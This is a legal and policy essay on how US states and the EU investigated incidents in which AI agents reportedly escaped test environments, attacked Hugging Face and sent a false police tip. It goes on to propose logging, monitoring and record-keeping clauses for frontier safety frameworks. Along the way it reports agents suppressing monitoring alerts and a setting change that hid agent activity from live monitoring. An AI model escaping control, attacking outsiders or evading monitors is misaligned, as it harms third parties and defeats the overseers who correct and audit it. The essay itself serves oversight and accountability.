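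A preservation demand cannot produce a monitoring log that nobody made. The court in the AKM case made a similar point when it observed that an employer cannot keep an injury record that never existed. If OpenAI did not record what its agents were doing in a particular test, the letter could not give investigators a log of it. If the law had required developers to log such tests, those logs would have existed before July.

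The letter also demanded that OpenAI protect staff who engage in protected whistleblowing or report unlawful or harmful activities. This is broader than SB 53's protection, which covers staff responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but a letter cannot give employees a new right to sue. Its practical value is probably as a warning, since OpenAI would have trouble claiming it had not known of the investigators' interest if it later punished an employee for talking to them.

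Finally, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. The request, which was not an order, conflicts somewhat with SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its own framework. A developer that has promised to test new models for hacking ability might break that promise by stopping the tests, and would know less about how dangerous the models were.

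### Subpoenas under general law

On 24 August Alabama, which had signed the letter, announced a subpoena compelling OpenAI to produce documents that the letter had only asked it to keep. The subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) is addressed to OpenAI's general counsel and relies on a power in the state's consumer-protection code. The state wants to know whether OpenAI violated the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

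Consumer-protection law lets a state without a frontier AI law demand documents, but it isn't well suited to this harm, because Hugging Face was broken into rather than misled as a customer. To prove deception, Alabama would probably need to show that OpenAI had told consumers something false about the safety of its products or research. OpenAI's published safety policies would be useful evidence, as SolarWinds's Security Statement was for the SEC.

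The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began its own inquiry into several developers, including OpenAI, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A senior FTC official called the inquiry the first formal US enforcement action over AI agents that had escaped control, according to a Reuters story relayed by IT之家 in *加州检察长向OpenAI发出传票，调查AI网络安全风险* (2026). The inquiry covers the whole industry and its risks to consumers.

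### California and the 2025 restructuring

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had a closer relationship with OpenAI than the other states' attorneys general did. In 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has followed the restructuring. Under the concession the group considers most important, directors making decisions about safety and security may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

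The agreement with California also required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a report by Politico. Bonta said in February 2026 that California had told OpenAI of the state's "ongoing interest" in the company's efforts to keep its products safe, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

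These concessions resemble the commitments BP made to OSHA after Texas City, although California obtained them before the harm. Some would be easier to enforce than others. If the agreement covers models still under test, investigators could ask for the committee's minutes to check whether it had reviewed a particular model before a particular test. It would be much harder to prove that a director had considered revenue as well as the mission.

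California Attorney General Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks. He announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

Bonta's office says in the complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. But OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so.

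OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. Many of the incidents may have been trivial, since an agent that briefly opens a forbidden web page has also escaped control. The state had to ask for the figure because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report losses of control that hurt nobody.

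### What California charged

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its public benefit corporation in San Francisco. The complaint makes two claims under general state law. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is for public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community. Neither is a direct claim for SB 53's civil penalties.

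Process failures are nevertheless central to the state's argument. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had left the test environment. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, the state also says OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for.

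California is using the framework much as the UK's data protection authority used policies that Interserve had failed to follow. The framework sets out the precautions OpenAI thought necessary, so the state has less need to convince a judge of its own theory of safe testing. Because OpenAI had published the framework, it also supports the charge that the company misled the public.

If OpenAI did break its framework, California could arguably have sought up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. Bonta has not explained why the complaint does not seek those penalties directly. A likely reason is that the state wants orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models and make it give up profits from the alleged violations, and SB 53's penalties would do neither. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had also shown that OpenAI could contest what its framework meant, and the company now had two such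 documents.

The penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. A court could instead count misleading statements or the people who relied on them, and the total might then be much larger. The court orders are probably a greater threat to OpenAI than the penalties.

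The state must persuade a court that OpenAI's research endangers the public or that the company's safety statements were misleading, and either is harder to prove than a missing report. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesman told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

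### The European Commission's requests

In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office then sent both companies formal requests for information. The fines available under the AI Act since August gave the companies a reason to answer that they did not have when providing documents was voluntary.

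Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, spoke about the requests on 9 and 14 October without naming the companies. She said they covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On security, the Commission wanted to know whether developers ran models in environments the models could not break out of. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

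On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. No formal case was open when Stanciuc wrote on 6 December.

One possible charge, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, is that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could ask for the risk assessment that covered the tests and check whether it considered that a model might attack an outsider. If it did not, the gap would be like Grok's absence from X's risk reports. If it did, the Commission could ask what OpenAI or Anthropic had done about the risk.

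This would be easier than the Temu case in one respect, because the Commission would not need to buy chargers to show that the danger was real. But an attack does not by itself prove that the assessment was inadequate, just as the hack in the Bulgarian tax agency case did not by itself prove that security was inadequate. A developer could argue that even a careful assessment can fail to prevent an escape.

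The main objection is that both incidents happened during testing, and Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. If that exclusion covers every test of an unreleased model, the companies had no duty under the Act to assess the risks of those tests.

The Commission has two possible replies. The first is that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, and the word "development" would mean little if the duty began only at release. The second is that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. If the preview was available in the EU, the exclusion may not cover later tests of that model. The second reply applies to fewer cases but seems stronger, because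 it does not require a court to read the exclusion narrowly. It would not apply to the unreleased model that took part in the attack, and may not apply to Anthropic's incident.

A broad exemption for research would leave a large gap, because developers sometimes switch off safeguards during tests, as OpenAI did in July to measure its models' hacking ability. A narrow exemption would put much of a developer's daily research under the Commission's supervision. Legislators who wanted to protect research may not have foreseen that it could lead to break-ins at outside organisations.

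### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In another July incident, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions by Claude on real websites and called their overall impact minimal. Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

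The false police tip is a harder test of incident-reporting duties than the Hugging Face attack because it went unnoticed for two months. SB 53's reporting deadline runs only from discovery, so that delay would not have breached the Act even if a lower harm threshold had brought the tip within its scope. The shorter 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would not help with late discovery either.

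Legislators could start the reporting period when a developer should have known of an incident, as Ireland's data protection authority did in the Twitter case. Alternatively, they could require developers to monitor what their models do on the internet. Either rule would need a standard for adequate monitoring. A developer may run millions of agent sessions, and a form submitted to a public website can look much like any other web request.

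Some incidents may also involve models that SB 53 does not cover, because the law applies only to models above a computing threshold. Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller models, may fall below it. A false tip from a smaller model could still send detectives after an innocent person.

### What process obligations contributed

Most of what authorities had learned by early December came from sources other than process obligations.

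| Step | Main source or legal basis |
|---|---|
| Detection of the Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face's own monitoring |
| Public accounts in July and August | Statements by the two companies, and press reports |
| Preservation letter, 3 August | General law on evidence and consumer protection |
| Alabama and California subpoenas | General powers of investigation |
| Figure of more than 80 losses of control | OpenAI's answers to California's investigators |
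| EU requests for information | AI Act |
| California's lawsuit | General state law, with OpenAI's own policies as evidence |

In the EU, the AI Act's process duties gave the Commission grounds to demand documents that the companies had not volunteered. In California, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework served as evidence. But OpenAI first published it in 2023, before any law required one, so the state could probably have used it the same way without SB 53. No authority is publicly known to have charged either company separately over a missing or late document in these incidents.

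SB 53 requires OpenAI to give the state confidential summaries of internal risk. If those summaries left out a danger that OpenAI's staff knew about, Bonta's office could use them later in the case.

OpenAI's disclosures were also less voluntary than they appear in the table. Hugging Face had already announced the breach and told the FBI before OpenAI came forward, so staying silent would have been risky. Companies have less incentive to disclose incidents that no outsider has noticed, which may be why so many of the 80 remained private.

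Relying on victims to detect attacks works better for some victims than for others. Hugging Face, a technology company, could recognise an intrusion by AI agents and stop it. The Philadelphia police received a message that their system filed as spam, and had no way of knowing that an AI model under Anthropic's control had sent it.

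## Designing frontier AI safety frameworks for use in investigations

California learned of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control only because it asked, and it could check the company's conduct against the company's framework only where the framework was specific. Developers could write frameworks that are more useful to investigators, and legislators could require them to. Most ideas for doing this come from people with other aims, such as helping companies manage their own risks or letting outsiders review the companies. Applying them to investigations is an inference, and the sample clauses here are illustrations that no developer has adopted.

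### Promises an outsider can check

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Scores were low partly because the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which let a company do almost anything without breaking its promise. The scores measure what companies published, so a company with a low score may still have good internal practices.

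Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest replacing optional clauses with "if-then" commitments. Their example is Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions about a model. They would have the company name the conditions that trigger a consultation. A clause of that kind might read:

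> If a model scores above 60% on the company's network-attack test, two outside experts will review the results before any further test with internet access. The company will record their names and the dates of their reviews.

An investigator could check this promise with the test score and the two dated reviews. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, was about what the framework meant and about an ability that OpenAI could not measure properly.

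Homewood and colleagues also describe how to turn a framework into a list of controls that a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no". For example, a company might aim to keep its safety case accurate after it releases a model. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) The controls could include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing possible threats every quarter. The proposal is for voluntary reviews, but the same list would suit an investigator, since a control marked "no" is close to a provable breach.

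Precise promises are less flexible. A 60% threshold may be wrong within months, and staff may focus on the score instead of the danger. Under SB 53 a developer can change the threshold if it publishes its reasons, although outsiders may then suspect it of lowering its standards.

### Who decided, when and why

Engineers in safety-critical industries keep hazard logs to list the ways a system could cause harm and track what people are doing about each one. A "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that frontier AI developers could use such methods and should start keeping these records early in development. In their view, a developer that only tests a finished model and finds no problem has not shown that it made careful decisions along the way.

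Investigators would benefit mainly from the dates. OpenAI gave the Italian authority an undated assessment of its legal basis, and Snap could attribute its "high" risk rating to a clerical error because nobody had recorded the original decision properly. A framework could prevent both problems:

> Before each internal test with reduced safeguards, the test lead will record the possible harms, the precaution against each, any objection from staff, and who accepted the remaining risk and why. Nobody may edit an entry, so corrections go in a new one.

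Such records take time to keep and can become a formality. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case is used only to rubber-stamp a decision.

A named officer should also sign, and the signature should be permanent, unlike those that some Siemens managers put on removable sticky notes. An early text of California's vetoed SB 1047 (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Few frameworks name anyone comparable. When the 12 frameworks were scored, the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

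A signature for each test would probably be more useful than a yearly certificate, because it covers fewer facts:

> The chief safety officer will sign each decision to accept remaining risk and list every requirement of this framework that the test does not meet.

If the officer knows of a gap, the signed statement either omits it and is false, or lists it and shows that the company knew. But the officer may become a scapegoat for the chief executive's decisions, and cautious officers may refuse to sign anything until lawyers have rewritten it.

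### Logs, training records and retention

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Logs of agents' actions therefore need to be protected from the agents themselves, as well as from managers who want to conceal something.

In a tamper-evident log, software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each entry and includes it in the next entry. If somebody alters Tuesday's entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in Wednesday's. Somebody with full control could recalculate every later hash, so the company also needs to leave copies with an outsider:

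> The company will record every agent action in a log that neither the agents nor the test team can alter. It will send the log's latest hash to an outside custodian every 24 hours.

This reveals changes to the log but not actions that were never recorded. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found a related weakness. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), changing a single software setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the live monitoring missed it. A developer could reduce this risk by regularly checking that the number of agents in the log matches the number it started.

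Complete logs are expensive to store and may contain personal data. A record of attacks that nearly worked would also be useful to anyone who stole it.

Training records should show who was qualified to do a particular job. The UK data protection authority could point to one untrained Interserve employee who had forwarded a phishing email, which was more useful than a company-wide completion rate would have been. For internal tests, the clause could be:

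> Only people who have passed the supervisors' course in the previous 12 months may supervise a test with reduced safeguards. The company will record the date, the version of the course and the result.

The course would take staff away from other work, and passing it does not prove that they learned much. Keeping the version that staff took at least lets an investigator check whether it covered the problem that later occurred.

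How long a developer keeps these records should depend on how long the state has to bring a case. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers redacted documents but not the logs and minutes behind them, and the Act sets no time limit for bringing a case. California's general one-year limit on suits for statutory penalties owed to the state probably applies, while the Unfair Competition Law allows four years. The attorney general could therefore lose the right to seek SB 53's penalties long before the developer may discard the redacted documents.

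An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied retention to the life of the model. Developers would have kept unredacted safety protocols for as long as the model was in use plus five years, according to the National Law Review. A framework could apply a similar rule to the underlying records:

> The company will keep every record that this framework requires for as long as it uses the model, and for six years afterwards.

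Keeping records for six years would cover the four-year limit and leave some time for an investigation. But opponents in unrelated lawsuits could demand the same records, so long retention adds legal risk as well as storage costs. Nor does keeping records longer allow an agency to bring a charge that has expired, which was OSHA's problem in the AKM case.

### Incidents that hurt nobody

SB 53 misses most near misses because legislators narrowed it. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that limited some categories of critical safety incident to those causing actual harm. A framework could use a wider definition:

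> An incident is any event in which a model reaches a network, account or computer outside the limits of its test plan, even if nobody is harmed. This includes events during internal tests. The company will log every incident. It will inform the state within 72 hours of having reason to believe that a model reached somebody else's system.

The definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, the three intrusions by Anthropic's model, and an August 2026 case mentioned by Charnock and colleagues, in which a Meta model being tested reached the internet and compromised another company's systems. It would probably also cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, if nobody had authorised the model to submit forms to real websites.

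The phrase "reason to believe" follows New York's amended law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the 72 hours for reporting an incident begin when a developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore cannot delay its report by taking weeks to reach a formal conclusion, but it could still avoid starting the 72 hours by not looking for incidents.

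The main drawback is the volume of incidents. OpenAI alone admitted to more than 80 losses of control, many of them perhaps trivial, which is why the sample clause requires the company to log every incident but report only those affecting outsiders. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The two-level definition is one way to address both concerns, though the Carnegie report does not propose it.

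Officials would need to interpret incident counts carefully, because a developer with good monitoring will report more incidents than one with poor monitoring. If the state inspects the developers that report the most incidents, it will repeat OSHA's mistake of rewarding employers for low injury figures.

### Access and penalties

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so officials have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and their own suspicions. That fits poorly with the "trust but verify" approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended before the law passed.

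New York has gone somewhat further by creating an office, funded by fees on developers, to enforce its RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). Before legislators amended it, the act would also have given the attorney general unredacted safety protocols and required a yearly independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

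A developer could grant access through its own framework:

> Within ten working days of a written request, the company will show the attorney general any record that this framework requires. The request need not allege harm.

SB 53 obliges a developer to follow its own framework. If the framework promised to show officials records on request, refusing would arguably break the law, even though the Act gives the attorney general no new power to demand documents. Few developers would volunteer this promise, so legislators would probably have to require it. Developers could reasonably fear leaks and open-ended searches. Letting officials read the most sensitive records on company premises would reduce the risk of leaks, and limiting the duty to listed records would reduce the risk of open-ended searches.

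Setting high enough penalties also requires legislation. In the earlier example, a log raised the chance of proving the offence from 0.2 to 0.6, and the penalty for not having one had to exceed about 44% of the fine for the offence. If a developer faced a $200 million fine over an incident, the penalty for having no log would have to exceed about $89 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the Assembly analysis, but that would also have been far too little. The AI Act's ceiling, $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, would be enough.

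An adverse inference could do most of the work instead. With a penalty of only $1 million, it would have to raise the chance of proof without a log from 0.2 to almost 0.6. A statute could provide:

> If a developer cannot produce a required record, the court will presume that the record would have supported the state's account, unless the developer proves that it took reasonable care to make and keep the record.

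The exception protects a developer that loses its log in a fire despite sensible backups. It also complicates the charge, because the two sides can argue about whether the exception applies. A developer with a damaging log might still prefer to forge a better one, which is another reason to leave hashes of the log with an outsider.

### Two clauses and one incident

Suppose a developer tests the hacking ability of an unreleased model over a weekend, using 300 agents with their usual safeguards switched off. A software update stops the monitoring system at 1.10am on Saturday. At 3.40am an agent finds a misconfigured internet connection, and later copies 2,000 customer records from a delivery company. Staff notice at 8.30am on Monday that the monitoring has stopped. The delivery company discovers the theft eleven days later and complains to the attorney general. The developer has no duty to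 report the incident under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived nobody.

In one version of the story, the developer's framework contains this clause:

> We will monitor models appropriately during internal testing and take action where necessary.

In the other version, it contains this one:

> During any internal test with reduced safeguards, an automated system will check every agent action within five minutes, and a trained supervisor will be on duty. If the system stops for ten minutes, the supervisor will end the test within the next ten minutes. The company will keep the action log, the alerts, the duty roster and the supervisors' training records for six years.

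| | Vague clause | Precise clause |
|---|---|---|
| What the investigator could ask for | Any records of monitoring, without knowing which exist | The action log, alerts, roster and training records for that weekend |
| What the investigator would have to prove | That the monitoring was not appropriate, probably with expert evidence | That monitoring stopped at 1.10am and the test was still running after 1.30am |
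| Possible charges under SB 53 | Breaking the framework, if the court accepts the state's reading of "appropriately" | Breaking the framework by continuing the test, and separately if no trained supervisor was on duty |
| If no log exists | No separate charge, because the developer never promised a log | A further charge for the missing log |

Under the precise clause, the first breach occurred more than two hours before the agent escaped. If the supervisor had ended the test by 1.30am, the agent would not have reached the delivery company. The investigator can therefore bring a simple charge that also helps to explain the harm. If the court counted the late stop, the missing supervisor and the missing log as three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

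The vague clause is of some use here, because most judges would doubt that 55 hours without monitoring were appropriate once they knew about them. But the gap would be hard to discover, because the developer never promised to record when its monitoring was running. If the gap had lasted only 25 minutes, experts would have disputed whether it breached the vague clause, while the precise clause would still have settled the matter.

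The precise clause has a weakness too, because it does not cover the badly configured connection. A developer could comply with it fully while an agent stole the data in four minutes. The word "appropriately" in the other clause could cover failures the drafter did not foresee. A good framework would probably contain both clauses, much as workplace-safety law combines detailed rules with a general duty to remove recognised hazards.

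### Will people stop writing things down?

Homewood and colleagues warn that a review showing that a company knew of a danger and did not respond properly may help establish negligence in a later lawsuit. Employees may therefore withhold information from reviewers or move sensitive discussions to channels that are not recorded. A framework designed to produce evidence would give them more reason to do so.

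Google's deleted chats show that the concern is realistic. The company's internal messaging service deleted many one-to-one chats after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them, and Google left that choice to employees even after litigation had begun. In an antitrust case over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found in March 2023 that the company had failed to preserve relevant chats and had intended to keep them out of the litigation. He later told the jury it could infer that the lost messages were unfavourable to Google, and the jury found against the company that December.

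Two other judges were more lenient. In the US government's case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the deletions in August 2024 but imposed no sanction, because a sanction would not have changed his conclusion that Google had broken the law. Judge Leonie Brinkema did much the same in April 2025 in a case over online advertising. So an adverse inference is a less reliable threat than the calculation above assumes. When the other evidence is strong, a judge may not need the inference, and the company then faces no extra penalty for the missing messages.

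The rulings concerned a general duty to preserve evidence, which begins when a company can foresee a lawsuit. A framework can require records earlier, before anything has gone wrong, but it should require only a few specific ones. Requiring a developer to keep every conversation about safety would probably fail, as the SEC's experience with bankers' text messages suggests, and would discourage the informal arguments in which engineers find mistakes.

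Developers may instead send the sensitive analysis through lawyers. US courts generally protect confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Homewood and colleagues count this privilege as an advantage of using a law firm for compliance reviews, but it would hinder investigators. Brinkema criticised Google for misusing the privilege as well as for deleting its chats.

The protection has limits. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered Capital One, a US bank, to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. The bank had arranged the work through its lawyers, but the court thought the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway for business reasons. A developer would have similar trouble claiming privilege over a hazard log that its published framework requires, though it could still protect a lawyer's advice about the log.

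Legislators could try to encourage candour by protecting internal analysis. Some states tried this with privileges for environmental audits, but Arlen and Kraakman thought the privileges created poor incentives. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed the privileges and in 1995 instead reduced penalties for companies that found violations through their own audits, disclosed them promptly and corrected them. Short and Toffel found that companies which disclosed violations later improved their compliance. This gives the agency's approach some support, although companies that disclose voluntarily may be unusually willing to improve.

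For frontier AI, a rule that limits how the state uses an analysis therefore looks better than one that hides the analysis. For example, a court could be barred from treating a staff member's written warning as proof of negligence if the developer investigated the warning within 30 days and recorded its response. The warning would still be available as evidence of what happened. Some developers would investigate only for show, but even then the record would contain a date, a name and a reason that someone could examine later.

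### Will developers promise less?

A developer can also avoid being held to a precise promise by deleting it from its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* documents several promises that developers weakened in 2025 and 2026.

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside testers will test safeguards | The company "may" give outside testers unredacted publications |
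| xAI, February to August 2025 | Notify law enforcement immediately | The company "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 to version 3, 2025 | Threshold includes doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research | Threshold refers only to "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 to version 3, 2025 | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does so |
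| Anthropic, version 3, 2026 | Pause unilaterally in some circumstances | No unilateral pause commitment |

Anthropic published extensive reasons for its change, but the study found no clear justification for the other changes. The study cautions that a company may weaken a public promise while improving its internal practice, or drop a promise because it was badly designed.

The timing of these changes makes it hard to attribute them to the law. xAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, although xAI's came in the month when the EU's duties began to apply. Anthropic made its change after SB 53 took effect, but competition between developers may explain it just as well as legal risk does. Developers have weakened promises even when breaking them carried little or no penalty. It is still unknown whether penalties make this worse, though Mowshowitz's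 argument that SB 53 punishes good commitments is a reason to expect that they do.

If the law set minimum content for frameworks, a developer could not reduce its obligations by promising less. Legislators could take some of that content from existing frameworks. A company that adopted the best existing promise from any of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This suggests that much stronger frameworks are feasible, but some of the best promises come from companies outside the leading five, and those companies may face less pressure to carry them out. A legal minimum could also become the most that any developer offers. Record-keeping requirements seem the safest place to start, because a rule about dating and signing decisions will go out of date more slowly than a rule about which test to use.

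A framework could also limit when changes take effect. A developer might promise that any weaker version will take effect 30 days after publication and will not apply to tests already under way. SB 53 lets developers publish material changes up to 30 days after making them, so investigators may now have to work out which unpublished version was in force. The delay would need an exception for changes that reduce risk, in case an existing promise turned out to be dangerous.

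### Outside reviewers and restrained prosecutors

Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent firm check whether a developer follows its framework, which they distinguish from checking whether the framework itself is good. They suggest a review every 12 months for companies that want to do more than the minimum. The review could catch a neglected duty before an accident. It would also leave a dated report of what management knew, which an investigator could use if the company did not act on the findings.

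Reviewers can be wrong or too lenient, particularly when they want to keep a large client. They also need access to sensitive material, which can create a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Some developers limit what a review can establish. Anthropic's framework provides for reviews about once a year but restricts them to procedural compliance. None of the 12 frameworks included a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

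Charnock and colleagues recommend closer scrutiny through embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer with access similar to its staff's. They want the assessors to be there continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have editorial control over those reports. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such assessors.

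METR carried out the first assessment of this kind at Anthropic in March. The second showed why access should be ready beforehand. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two they had planned. They could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Assessors who already knew the systems could have started sooner, and a framework that required complete, searchable logs would also have helped.

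Embedded assessors should not replace investigators. Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before the assessors publish, and a developer that expected an assessor's notes to reach prosecutors might restrict access. It would be sensible for the state to obtain the developer's own logs and decision records directly, and to seek the assessors' notes only when those records are missing or appear false. This approach is an inference from the legal risks that Charnock and colleagues describe, and they do not propose it themselves.

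Prosecutors could also commit to charging process breaches only when the breach had some bearing on a harm. Developers would then have less to fear from honest mistakes, and the public would learn more from each case. This policy would address much of Richman and Stuntz's complaint about pretextual charges. The SEC adopted something similar when it stopped prioritizing stand-alone cases about text messages.

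Applied strictly, such a policy would remove the main advantage of a process charge, because the state would face the same difficulty in proving that a missing log caused the theft from the delivery company as it would in the substantive case. It would be enough for the state to show that the developer had neglected a precaution against that kind of harm, or that the missing record made the incident harder to investigate. The weekend without monitoring would meet this looser test, but a framework review that was two weeks late would not.

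Some duties should be exempt from even the looser test. A developer that publishes no framework or refuses an official request for records may prevent anyone from discovering a harm. For those breaches, routine checks and modest fixed penalties make more sense than waiting until someone is harmed. The largest penalties could then be reserved for breaches that contributed to an incident or concealed how it happened.
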